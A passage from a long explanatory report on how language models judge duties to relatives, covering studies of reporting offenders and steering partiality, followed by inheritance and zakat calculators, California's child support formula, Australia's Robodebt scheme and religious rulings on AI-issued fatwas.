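The reporting rate is the share of prompts to which a model answers yes. When asked whether reporting is right, every model had a median rate above 0.9 across the 16 combinations of severity and closeness. The average rate was only about 0.5 when the question was whether people report, and above 0.9 when it was "do you report it". The rate fell on all three questions as the offender became closer to the witness, considerably for whether people report and much less for the other two.

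One prompt described a best friend breaking into a house to steal valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report him, because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act. It also answered that people do not report a friend in such a case, because of loyalty and the pain of betraying him.

The two answers are compatible, although the paper calls them inconsistent and warns that such advice may seem detached from how people actually reason. Someone can believe that most people would protect a best friend and also that they shouldn't. Predicting judgments is a different task from settling an open question, and the models kept the two apart when the researchers asked about them separately. An adviser that treated its predictions as recommendations would be worse, and would make the same mistake as the Norwegian care managers.

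The wording of the questions also makes the gap harder to interpret. A typical prompt describes someone who witnesses a burglary by *their* best friend, then ends with the question "Do you report it in that situation?" "You" could mean the burglar's friend or a third party who has learned of the burglary and owes the burglar no special loyalty. A model that takes the second reading could answer that it would report the burglary even if it gives friendship a good deal of weight. And a yes to "is it right to report it?" doesn't establish that staying silent would be wrong, since many people think reporting a brother is admirable but not required.

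Little evidence shows whether the predictions are accurate. Four annotators judged 80 of the scenarios, and the models' predictions ranked them in a similar order. But the annotators judged whether someone *should* report the offence, not whether people do. The paper acknowledges that without human answers to its full set of scenarios, it can't establish how well the predictions match real behaviour. It also describes the procedure inconsistently, with three runs of each prompt in the main text but one in the appendix.

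The researchers counted moral words in the models' explanations to see which values the models appealed to. Words such as "justice" and "theft" counted towards fairness, and "loyalty" and "family" towards loyalty. This measure is crude because it ignores context. A reply that family ties should make no difference would count towards loyalty because it contains "family", and so would a reply about defrauding "the company", because "company" is also on the loyalty list. "Duty" counts towards authority, even in a sentence about a duty to one's brother. However, a classifier that estimates the moral content of a whole text produced similar patterns. In both analyses, loyalty was more prominent when a model predicted what people do than when it judged what is right.

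The researchers also tested four versions of OLMo, a smaller model whose developers publish more about its training, and the results varied a great deal. In one version, the rate of reporting offences was 0.835 for what is right and 0.111 for what people do. In another, the rates were 0.577 and 0.747, so it predicted that people report offences more often than it judged they should. The comparison suggests that the type of training a model gets after learning to predict text matters. It can't show that such training created the gap between the two rates, because all four versions had already had it.

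### Measuring a shift towards family

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on a larger collection of dilemmas called Contextual MoralChoice. Each dilemma offers two actions, one of which breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". The rules come from Bernard Gert's list, which Delphi Hybrid also used. The collection has 302 basic dilemmas and 178 relational variations, in which the person who benefits from breaking the rule becomes someone close, such as "your brother". Other variations spell out the good consequences of breaking the rule or describe the victims' suffering vividly.

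In one dilemma, a criminal gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. In the relational variation, the gang has kidnapped "your family". Sauter and Schirmer asked each model about each version 60 times, with three different wordings, both orders of the two actions, and ten repetitions of each. The share of answers that choose to kill the leader gives an estimate of p, the probability that the model breaks the rule. For a dilemma x and its variation v(x), the contextual preference shift is

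shift = p(break the rule in v(x)) − p(break the rule in x).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model chooses to kill the leader in 18 of 60 answers when the hostages are strangers and in 24 of 60 when they are family. Then p, the share of answers that choose killing, rises from 0.30 to 0.40, a shift of 0.10. The model refuses to kill most of the time in both versions, so its most common answer doesn't change. But if each user asked once, about four in ten would be told to kill the leader to save their family, compared with three in ten when the hostages were strangers.

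A model's sensitivity to one kind of variation is the average of its shifts over many dilemmas. Most averages were between 0.05 and 0.15, and nearly all the models became more willing to break rules under all three kinds of variation. A model's initial strictness made little difference to the size of its shifts.

Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of a given dilemma. The share of people who chose to break the rule took the place of p. The table compares the participants' average shifts with those of the models, grouped by developer.

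| Group | Good consequences | Vivid suffering | Someone close |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| OpenAI | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| Meta | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| DeepSeek | 0.095 | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.031 |
| Mistral and models based on it | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.045 |

People shifted most when the person affected was close to them, while every group of models shifted most when the dilemma stated the good consequences. Some individual models were exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was less sensitive to consequences than to suffering or closeness.

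The difference between people and models is less certain than it appears from the table. The figures for models come from 108 dilemmas and those for people from only 20. For people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.19 for the shift towards someone close and from 0.04 to 0.13 for good consequences. These intervals overlap so much that a second survey could easily reverse the order of the two. The survey also asked people to go with their gut feeling. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that this may have favoured closeness and suffering, which people respond to quickly, over consequences, which take more thought.

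On the basic dilemmas, people chose to break the rule about 57% of the time, while 19 of the 22 models usually kept to it.

### Where the models depart from people

The average effect of closeness on a model's responses can match the average for people even if the effect appears in different dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer therefore checked whether closeness affected each model's responses most in the same dilemmas where it affected people's most. The correlation was positive for 18 of the 22 models, but usually weak. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only Qwen2-7B-Instruct reached that, at 0.47, and with 22 models, one such result could be due to chance. GPT-5.1, one of the newest models in the test, had a correlation of 0.03.

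The differences between people and models varied by dilemma. People changed their answers a lot when the relationship turned them from an observer into a carer, for example when they would be breaking the law for a parent instead of a stranger. Many models changed theirs much less, or inconsistently. Some came closer to people when the relationship brought an obvious duty of care, as with a decision about a sibling's rehabilitation. Explicit orders had a strong effect on the models. When the user was under military orders to stand down while civilians were at risk, all three kinds of variation changed people's answers considerably but hardly changed the models' answers. Sauter and Schirmer attribute this to training that rewards models for following instructions.

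People also gave little weight to closeness, even to family ties, when the relationship did not override a professional duty, which fits what McManus and colleagues found with Debbie and her students. The models' answers often still depended on closeness in such cases, as though the word "brother" mattered wherever it appeared.

The dilemmas cover some duties much better than others. There are 49 relational variations about killing but only three about promises, although promises are among the most common sources of special obligations. More importantly, both tests set loyalty to someone close against a rule that protects other people, whereas the daughter can take her mother in without breaking any law. Her mother's claim competes instead with her children's need for her and with her own life. A model could be very strict about reporting a thieving brother and still tell the daughter that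 she owes her mother a great deal, or the other way round.

### Whether the models or the people are wrong

One explanation of the gap is that the models undervalue family ties. Their developers train them to be cautious and acceptable to a wide public, and an answer that favours impartial rules is safer for a company than one that helps a user shield a relative. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* similarly suggests that training may give general norms priority over social sensitivity. If so, the models' impartiality would reflect what their developers chose to reward, whether or not impartiality is right.

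People's loyalty to relatives may have an equally doubtful source. McManus and colleagues point to the evolutionary theory that natural selection favours helping relatives because they share one's genes. That would lead people to feel obligations to their relatives whether or not those obligations were real. Philosophers have also long raised doubts about what children owe their parents. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one objection is that parents had to provide food and shelter, so children may owe them nothing for it, just as taxpayers do not owe the state thanks for public services. Another is that such obligations seem to give an unfair advantage to people who happen to have children.

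Neither account of where a judgment comes from is enough to show that it is mistaken. Evolution probably also explains why parents love their children, and hardly anyone concludes that they should stop. McManus and colleagues' results also count against the idea that people are simply biased towards relatives, because participants preferred the impartial choice when Debbie's role called for it. They seem to follow a norm about when family should come first, though that norm could still be wrong.

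Which answer seems more reasonable also depends on the case. If a son beats someone so badly that the victim needs hospital treatment, the victim has a strong claim that the son's parents not simply cover it up, and the son's mother would be a poor judge of that claim. But almost nobody outside the family would expect a brother to report his sister for adding $20 to an expense claim. The median rates above 0.9 combine cases as different as these, so they can't show whether the models are too harsh about small offences.

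Surveys can't settle the matter either. If people shifted by 0.122 and a model by 0.067, that would show only that the model was less partial than those people were when answering quickly. The sample was mostly young, and 86% identified with European cultures. A different sample might have shifted by 0.2, and the model would have seemed less accurate even though nothing about families had changed.

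Sauter and Schirmer also found that they could adjust partiality directly. In a small Llama model, they measured how internal activity differed between dilemmas about strangers and the same dilemmas about family. They then added a multiple of that difference, from −5 to +5, to that activity while the model processed new dilemmas. According to their fitted line, the average shift towards family was about 0.06 with no adjustment, about 0.14 at the highest setting and slightly below zero at the lowest. The adjustments lowered the model's scores on tests of other abilities by between one and three percentage points.

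A developer could therefore pick a setting of about +4 and give the model roughly the same average shift as the people in the survey, but would have no more reason than before to trust its advice about a person's mother. Someone must first decide how much partiality is right, just as someone must choose the weights in a weighted sum of welfare. Sauter and Schirmer leave this open, though they suggest that a legal assistant may need to ignore relationships that a personal assistant should take into account.

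### Telling competence from imitation

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and co-authors, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that had merely been trained on many similar cases could imitate a competent adviser on familiar questions but fail on an unusual one.

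The distinction matters in practice. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where the paper's co-author Joshua May is a philosopher, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants. Nobody can test every case in advance, so it helps to know whether a model's good answers come from considerations that will also apply to the next patient.

Haas and colleagues recommend both confirmatory tests, which look for signs of competence, and adversarial tests, which try to expose a lack of it. The stories about John and Debbie would suit both kinds. A model that follows the norm people seem to follow should judge John more favourably for helping his cousin and Debbie more favourably for helping the student she doesn't know. An adversarial version could call the cousin "his aunt's daughter", or mention the relationship only in the middle of a long paragraph about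 the furniture. The verdict should stay the same, because neither change affects what John owes her. It might reasonably change if the cousin had once stolen from him. Researchers would need to write new stories, since the published ones may be in the models' training data.

A model that passed all these tests would show only that it responds to the considerations its testers think are relevant. Haas and colleagues say that a system used worldwide needs a new standard to deal with moral disagreement. If two cultures disagree about whether a married daughter's first duty is to her own parents or her husband's, testers have to choose one answer or accept both. If they accept both, they still need a way to tell reasonable answers from careless ones.

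Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, similarly criticise existing tests for using ready-made scenarios and for concentrating on whether a model predicts the right verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also doubt that existing evaluations adequately assess moral reasoning. The whistleblower prompts illustrate the problem with ready-made scenarios. Each contains only an offence and a relationship, so a model hardly has to work out what matters. The daughter's message to her chatbot might run to several paragraphs about her job, the teenagers' exams and a row with her brother at Christmas, and mention only in passing that her mother once begged never to be put in a home. A good adviser would notice that remark and ask about it, but a model gets no credit for asking in a test that accepts only yes or no.

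Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) present *MoReBench*, a newer test from the company Scale, as a measure of how models reason about moral problems from several points of view, rather than of the conclusions they reach. It could show that a model had overlooked the teenagers. But like Moor's proposal to judge machines by their justifications, it can't rule out that a model is only imitating good reasoning.

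### Other languages and newer models

Both the whistleblower test and Contextual MoralChoice used only English prompts. This matters especially for the question "do people report it?", because the prompt doesn't specify which people. A model's answer might reasonably be based on Americans, or on people who write in English online. In North Macedonia, where people regard neglect of one's parents as a public disgrace, the answer about reporting a father could be quite different. An English-speaking user there would get no warning that the prediction was about people elsewhere.

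*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* cites 2025 work in which Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave models trolley problems in several languages. In a trolley problem, someone must choose whose lives to save, usually among strangers. Such tests can show whether a model's answers depend on the language of the question, but they are only indirect evidence about duties to parents.

Some evidence suggests that the country where a company is based makes little difference. Sauter and Schirmer found no consistent difference between models from American, Chinese and European developers. Alibaba's Qwen models shifted towards relatives the least of any group, although they should have shifted a lot if Chinese companies built a stronger sense of family duty into their models. This may be partly because all four Qwen models were small, with eight billion parameters or fewer, and small models in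 general shifted little towards relatives. DeepSeek's two largest models shifted by about 0.107 on average, close to the figure for people.

For *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), Neuman, Coleman and Shah put the same questions and five classic dilemmas to models from eight companies, including Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. One was the Heinz dilemma, about a husband who can save his wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. The models broadly agreed in emphasising harm prevention and fairness, though they differed in how much weight they gave to obligations that come with a role. Neuman and colleagues suggest that a model might consistently put care and fairness above loyalty and authority because its developers trained it to, or because arguments for universal principles are especially common in public writing. In either case, agreement among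 the models would be poor evidence of agreement among people, because the companies train their models on similar texts with similar methods.

All these results also come from models that are no longer the newest. Sauter and Schirmer ran their tests in November 2025, and the whistleblower study included models as old as Claude 3.5 Haiku and o3-mini. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have since released more capable models, but these are not necessarily more or less loyal. In Sauter and Schirmer's comparison, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded less to context than older ones did, while newer models from Meta and DeepSeek responded more. Letting a model reason step by step before answering made little difference to its partiality. GPT-5.1's average shift towards family was 0.047 without such reasoning and 0.033 with it.

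## Calculators already in use for inheritance, alms and child support

People have calculated some of their duties to relatives for more than a thousand years. The word "algorithm" comes from the name of Muhammad ibn Musa al-Khwarizmi, a mathematician in Baghdad. His book on algebra, from around 820, deals with inheritance at length, because Islamic law gives many relatives a fixed fraction of an estate and the fractions can be hard to combine.

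Wills complicate the sums further. A bequest of more than a third of the estate needs the heirs' approval. Suppose a man has one son and leaves a friend a bequest equal to the son's share. Each would get half the estate, but that is more than a third, so unless the son approves, the friend gets 1/3 and the son gets 2/3.

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)* (2026), al-Khwarizmi offered a general method for whole classes of cases, not just solved examples. In modern terms, each case is a finite set of linear equations and inequalities. A program that eliminates one unknown at a time is certain to finish, so the halting problem does not arise. But someone must enter whether a son approves a bequest, because his approval waives a claim and cannot be calculated from the equations.

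### When the shares add up to more than the estate

Suppose a man leaves a wife, two daughters, a father and a mother. The wife is entitled to 1/8 of the estate, the daughters to 2/3 between them, and each parent to 1/6. In twenty-fourths, that is 3 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 27, so the heirs are entitled to 27/24 of the estate.

Sunni jurists scale every share down in the same proportion, a method called *awl*. They divide the estate into 27 parts instead of 24, so the wife gets 3/27, or 1/9. Shia jurists keep the wife's and parents' fractions unchanged and take the whole shortfall from the daughters, who get the remaining 13/24. The table shows both results for an estate of $216,000.

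| Heir | Prescribed share | Sunni rule | Shia rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | 1/8 | 1/9 ($24,000) | 1/8 ($27,000) |
| Two daughters together | 2/3 | 16/27 ($128,000) | 13/24 ($117,000) |
| Father | 1/6 | 4/27 ($32,000) | 1/6 ($36,000) |
| Mother | 1/6 | 4/27 ($32,000) | 1/6 ($36,000) |

Either calculation takes a few lines of code, but jurists had to decide who should bear the shortfall, and one can argue for both answers. Scaling treats the heirs like the creditors of a bankrupt, who all lose the same proportion of what they are owed. But a widow without children would have received a quarter, so the daughters' existence has already halved the wife's share, and it may seem unfair to cut it again for their sake.

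The choice of rule is easy to see when the case is written as equations. *A Model-Theoretic Formalization of AlKhwaremis ilm alfaraid* (2026) works through the case of a woman who leaves a husband, entitled to 1/2, and two sisters, entitled to 2/3 between them. Let x be the husband's share, y each sister's share and s a scaling factor:

- x + 2y = 1 (the heirs receive the whole estate)
- 2x = s (the husband gets the fraction s of his 1/2)
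- 3y = s (each sister gets the same fraction s of her 1/3)

The solution is s = 6/7, x = 3/7 and y = 2/7. The first equation only makes the shares add up to 1, but the other two express the Sunni rule. A Shia programmer would replace those two with x = 1/2, and the same solver would then give each sister 1/4. The solver can be used to check that the equations have been applied correctly, but not to determine which equations to use.

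The prescribed shares can add up to more or less than the whole estate. If the man in the first example had outlived his father, they would add up to only 23/24. The heirs then divide the surplus in proportion to their shares, but Sunni schools of law disagree about whether a spouse can receive any of it. Under the usual rule, the wife gets only her prescribed $27,000. If she shared in the surplus, she would get 3/23 of the estate, or about $28,174.

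*Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes a question-answering system whose inheritance calculator handles such disagreements sensibly. When the schools differ, it shows each school's distribution side by side instead of choosing one. A family can then see that it has a choice to make and take the question to someone whose rulings it accepts.

### How language models do on inheritance cases

A conventional calculator gives reliable answers once somebody has entered the heirs correctly, but several groups have tested whether language models can work from a description in words. One set of tests comes from QIAS 2025, a competition in which many teams worked on the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, drafted multiple-choice questions from fatwas (jurists' answers to questions of religious law) on the website IslamWeb, and four experts in Islamic studies reviewed the questions.

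*Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025), a study by researchers in Qatar, tested seven models on 1,000 of these questions. OpenAI's o3 answered 93.4% correctly and Gemini 2.5 90.6%, though Gemini may have had some advantage because a model from the same family had drafted the questions. GPT-4.5 scored 74.0%, and the other four models scored between 42.9% and 48.8%. Random guessing among the six options would score about 17%. ALLaM, a small model built for Arabic, fell from 58.0% on the easier half to 27.8% on the harder half. Meta's LLaMA 3 supported one answer by quoting a verse of the Quran that does not exist.

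A high score on multiple-choice questions is also weak evidence that a model can apply the law. Bekhouche, Sellam and colleagues (2025), in *CVPD at QIAS 2025 Shared Task*, built a small program that ranks the options by how relevant their wording is to the question. It chose correctly 69.87% of the time without calculating anybody's share. The best large model they compared it with scored 87.6%. They present the small program as a cheap, private alternative that runs on a user's own device, but a family would be unwise to rely on it to divide an inheritance when it gets about three in ten questions wrong.

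In *MAWARITH*, Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026) removed the options and asked six models to solve 500 cases in full. Each model had to list the heirs, exclude relatives whom closer ones block, assign the initial shares, indicate whether to scale them, and give the final distribution. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 out of 1, and none of the five open models reached 0.45.

These scores include partial credit. Gemini listed exactly the right heirs in 390 of the 500 cases. It got the heirs, the initial shares and the type of adjustment all right in 372, or about 74%, so roughly one family in four would have received an answer with a mistake. Its mistakes were mainly about who inherits, and seldom about the adjustment. The weaker models often gave shares to a man's brothers and uncles when he had left a son, although a son excludes them.

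Some of the rules are hard to guess from general knowledge. If a man dies leaving his parents and four maternal half-sisters, his father blocks the sisters from inheriting, but on the majority view they still reduce his mother's share from 1/3 to 1/6. Bouchekif and colleagues found that some models identified the heirs correctly but gave the mother 1/3, quoting the first half of a verse whose second half contains the exception.

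The scoring is also lenient about amounts. Bouchekif and colleagues accept an initial share within 0.1 of the correct figure on a scale from 0 to 1, and they use the same tolerance for the final distribution, apparently on the same scale. The difference between 1/8 and 1/9 is only about 0.014. In the case of the wife, two daughters and parents, a model that gave the Shia distribution would get full marks for its final answer, even though the test follows Sunni law. So would a model that did not scale down the shares and distributed 27/24 of the estate. Both would lose the marks for naming the adjustment, but these are only a tenth of the total.

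The correct answers came from an existing online calculator, and experts added explanations and checked the complicated cases. So for a family that can fill in a form, the calculator is the better tool. A language model is more useful for turning "he left two wives and his late brother's boys" into the entries on the form. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026) describes an entry in the following year's competition in which a language model works from retrieved rules and conventional code checks its output. It also cites a rival entry that used a language model to handle the language and a separate program to do the mathematics.

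A system can have a calculator and still do badly. Fanar-Sadiq scored only 0.37 in the test of full cases, which suggests that its calculator either did not run or received the wrong list of heirs. None of these tests included a model released after March 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

### Gold, silver and who owes alms

Zakat, the alms that Muslims owe each year, is much simpler to calculate. The usual rate on savings is 2.5%, and people owe it only if their wealth reaches a threshold. *Fanar-Sadiq* gives two thresholds, the value of 85 grams of gold or of 595 grams of silver. Its calculator subtracts debts from assets and compares the result with the threshold.

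The two metals were once much closer in value. At illustrative prices of $100 a gram for gold and $1 for silver, the gold threshold is $8,500 and the silver threshold is $595. A woman with $5,000 in savings would owe nothing if the gold threshold applied and $125 if the silver one did. Zakat is due on the whole sum once it reaches the threshold, so someone with $8,499 would owe either nothing or about $212.

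A programmer who makes silver the default standard turns many more people into givers, some of them quite poor, while making gold the default reduces what reaches the people entitled to alms. A user who enters her savings and gets zero may not realise that she has relied on anyone's judgment. The choice belongs to whoever has the authority to rule for her, and the calculator could at least ask her which standard she follows.

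### A formula for child support

Legislators can also turn a duty into a formula. The Institute for Research on Poverty (2025), in a study of Wisconsin court orders, notes that every US state has a guideline for child support that courts presume to be correct. In California the main inputs are the number of children, each parent's income and how much time the child spends with each parent. For one child, the monthly payment is

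payment = K × (HN − H% × TN).

HN is the higher earner's monthly income after taxes and certain other deductions, TN is both parents' combined income, and H% is the share of time the child spends with the higher earner. K depends on a percentage from a table in the statute. When H% is 50% or less, the formula multiplies that percentage by 1 + H%.

Suppose a father has $5,000 a month, the mother has $3,000, and their daughter spends 20% of her time with him. For a combined income of $8,000 the table gives 25%, so K is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30. The father's payment is 0.30 × ($5,000 − 0.2 × $8,000), which is $1,020 a month. If the daughter spent half her time with him, K would be 0.375 and he would pay $375.

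The formula is based on a view of what parents owe. *Child Support*, the Judicial Council of California's 2026 draft review of the guideline, sets out the principles: both parents are responsible for their children, each should pay according to their ability, and children should share in the standard of living of both. It also compares the table's percentages with estimates of what families spend on children, and finds that they generally fall within the range of those estimates. Legislators had to choose the adjustment for time with much less evidence, because little data exists on how separated parents divide their spending.

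The people who set the child support table can make bad choices. Judges, court commissioners and lawyers noticed that, after a change in 2024, some parents on low and middling incomes owed more when the other parent earned more. For example, a father who has $3,000 a month and whose child never stays with him pays about $607, or about 20% of his income, if the mother has no income. If she earns $2,500, their combined income raises the rate to 25%, and he pays $750. The review suggests calculating the payment with and without her income and ordering the lower amount.

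The formula also assumes that a child has two parents. Under California law a child can have more, and the court should divide support according to the parents' incomes and time with the child, but the law gives no formula for this. The review's researchers have worked one out for any number of parents, although cases with more than two are rare.

The woman whose mother has dementia could use a calculator like this only if someone with authority had decided what share of a grown child's income or time a parent can claim. No theory of filial duty specifies that share. California could set a formula for child support because its legislators had the authority to choose the figures and its courts needed them.

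### When a court departs from the formula

Under section 4057 of California's Family Code, courts presume the formula's result is correct, but a parent can challenge it with evidence that it would be "unjust or inappropriate" in the particular case. The section's open-ended list of grounds includes cases where a child has special medical needs or a parent is so rich that the formula gives more than the child needs. Parents can also agree on a different amount, subject to the court's approval. A court that departs from the formula has to state its reasons.

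A commissioner makes this decision in cases involving a local child support agency, and a family court judge usually makes it in other cases. Software can calculate the $1,020, but a parent who thinks the figure is unjust can argue against it before the commissioner or judge, who has the power to change it.

The review's researchers examined 1,343 orders from ten counties, made between July 2023 and June 2024, and estimated that courts departed from the guideline in 16% of cases. In the sample, 94% of departures lowered the payment, on average from $842 to $492. Departures occurred in 32% of orders based on parents' agreements, compared with 15% of those from contested hearings. The most common recorded reason was the paying parent's basic living expenses.

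The true rate is uncertain because many files did not contain enough information to tell whether the court had followed the formula. When courts gave reasons, they often cited "hardship" without explaining what it was or which parent was suffering it.

Other states report very different figures. Oregon found departures from the formula in seven of 367 orders (about 2%), while Texas reported about 26%, New York 32% and Nevada 36%. The studies cover different years and kinds of case, so some of the variation may come from the method. The rate may also reflect either how well a formula fits most families or how willing judges are to depart from it.

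Departures also help improve the rule. Federal law requires each state to review its guideline at least every four years and to examine how often courts depart from it. Judges and commissioners in California told the researchers that they expected departures to increase because of the odd result for low earners. Judges and commissioners can correct a father's payment in an individual case while the legislature decides what to do about the table.

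In the review's focus groups, parents still complained that the calculation was opaque and gave too little weight to their individual circumstances. Some had a point about opacity, because the law uses K for both the table's percentage and the final multiplier, and a parent would have to follow two stages of algebra to find out why a payment had risen by $143.

### How averaging produced false debts

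Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of a government using a simple calculation to tell people, wrongly, that they owed it money. The Department of Human Services proposed the scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, and it began in 2015. The department compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. The annual figure does not show when in the year someone earned the money, so the department often spread it evenly over the year.

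Suppose a student receives a benefit for 13 fortnights and earns nothing. She then leaves the benefit and works for the other 13 fortnights of the year at A$2,000 a fortnight. She reports everything correctly, and her tax record shows A$26,000. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she reported no income.

Suppose, with invented rates, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. On the averaged figures, she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

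Averaging would have been accurate for someone with the same wage all year, but people on benefits often have irregular work or have just lost a job. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't match. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls warning about the problem in 2017 and thinking the government could not possibly have done it.

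Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a finding Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

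### Why the errors lasted four years

The department's arithmetic was correct, since A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000, but its rule was wrong. A person's entitlement depended on what she earned while receiving the benefit, and averaging replaced that fact with a guess. In the preface to the report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The method also did not produce accurate results, according to the summary published for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

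A Sunni family may think it harsh that a widow gets a ninth of an estate instead of an eighth, but their law requires shares to be scaled down when they add up to more than the whole. Robodebt's officials, by contrast, departed from the law, which already set out how to assess income. They programmed a different method because the tax data it used was easier to get.

The department also required people who received a notice to prove that its averaged estimate was wrong, which could mean finding payslips from as far back as 2010. A person who had lost her payslips, or whose old employer had closed, could end up with a debt simply because she had no evidence against it.

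A parent who disputes California's formula has a different burden, which is to show that a payment calculated from the evidence would be unjust. The state's earlier practice is a closer parallel. When a parent's income was unknown, local agencies asked courts for orders that assumed a full-time minimum-wage income, which for an unemployed parent could be as fictitious as the student's A$1,000. Legislators have since replaced this assumption with procedures for finding evidence of what the parent earns or could earn. Some guesswork remains. Among the orders in the review, courts had assigned an income to about 4% of paying parents, and about 18% of orders went through by default, usually because the parent had not responded.

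Australians could appeal against a Robodebt notice, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions. But each decision cancelled or changed only one person's debt, and the department kept using the same method for everyone else. People who didn't appeal, perhaps because they assumed the government's computer was right, didn't benefit.

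Public criticism had little more effect. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme had drawn heavy criticism by the end of 2016. The government continued the scheme until November 2019, when it announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports that the royal commission made 57 recommendations, including a body with the power to monitor automated decisions. This body could review welfare debts roughly as California's four-yearly review does child support, looking across many cases for results that a tribunal sees only one at a time. It would also need some way to make a department stop, because by 2017 the department had tribunal decisions and an expert's warning that averaging was wrong, and it kept sending the notices for two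 more years.

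## Religious authorities on rulings given by machines

A Muslim who uses a zakat calculator still needs to know whether to measure her savings against gold or silver, and traditionally she would ask a scholar. Observant Jews take similar questions to a rabbi. Some believers now ask a chatbot instead, so religious authorities have had to say whether its answer can count as a ruling.

### From a text to a person's duty

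A mufti is a jurist who answers questions of Islamic law with fatwas. Courts do not normally enforce a fatwa as they do a judge's decision, and the person who asked decides whether to follow it. A halakhic ruling, or *psak*, is a rabbi's decision about what Jewish law requires in a particular case, and it is more binding on the questioner. A chatbot user can reword a question and try again, but according to the Talmud, someone who hears from one sage that a thing is forbidden should not ask another sage to permit it.

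A hadith, or report about the Prophet Muhammad, shows why a jurist may need more than the words of a question. Muslims abstain from sex during the hours of fasting, and a kiss might lead to it. In a version Ahmad ibn Hanbal recorded in the ninth century, a young man asks whether he may kiss his wife while fasting, and the Prophet says no. An old man asks the same thing, and the Prophet says yes. He explains that the old man can control himself.

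Anyone in the room could see the difference between the two men, but a chatbot that received both questions as text would have no basis for answering them differently.

The Prophet's explanation does suggest a rule, though: a fasting man may kiss his wife if he can trust himself to stop there. Age only stands in for self-control, so an old man with little of it should presumably get the young man's answer. A programmer could write that rule down, and a chatbot could ask the user about his self-control. But somebody first has to see why the kiss matters and then find out whether this particular man is at risk. Al-Sharif (2026), in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, uses the traditional name *tahqiq al-manat* for verifying that the basis of a rule is present in the case. He adds that a mufti has to weigh the likely consequences of the answer.

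Rabbis also have to consider the circumstances behind a question. Broyde and Goldfeder (2026), in *What the Great Judge Richard Posner Helped Us Understand About Halacha*, note that Jewish legal sources distinguish between what people should ideally do and what a rabbi may accept afterwards, between ordinary circumstances and pressing need, and between a small inconvenience and a serious financial loss. A rabbi asked about doubtful food an hour before the Sabbath may therefore need to know what else the family has to eat.

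Jewish law also covers the case of the woman whose mother has dementia. Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist, wrote that when a parent's mind fails, the child should try to treat the parent as their condition requires. If the parent becomes so disturbed that the child cannot bear it, the child may leave and instruct others to provide proper care. His contemporary Abraham ben David objected that a child who leaves has nobody to instruct. Even if the daughter knew both texts, she would still have to work out whose view to follow, and whether exhaustion after a year of broken nights counts as being unable to bear it.

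### Egypt's and Jordan's answers

Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's official body for issuing fatwas, has ruled that relying on AI for a fatwa is not lawful. The ruling, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, replies to someone who often asked AI applications for religious rulings. It allows the use of AI for lawful purposes, on the principles that technology is permissible in itself and that a means takes the same ruling as its purpose.

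Dar al-Ifta objects partly to the quality of the applications' answers, which may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings and do not come from a sound method of deriving law from its sources. It also quotes the jurist al-Qarafi, who held that a ruling based on custom changes when the custom does. If a son has to give his needy parents reasonable support, for example, someone has to know what counts as reasonable in Cairo at the time.

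Other reasons concern who may give a fatwa. A mufti must be a legally accountable Muslim, honest, upright, of sound mind and capable of deriving rulings. Even a program that never made a mistake would fail the first condition. But Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta bases its verdict mainly on what "current applications" cannot do, such as adjusting to the time, place and circumstances of a question, which seems to leave room for a better program.

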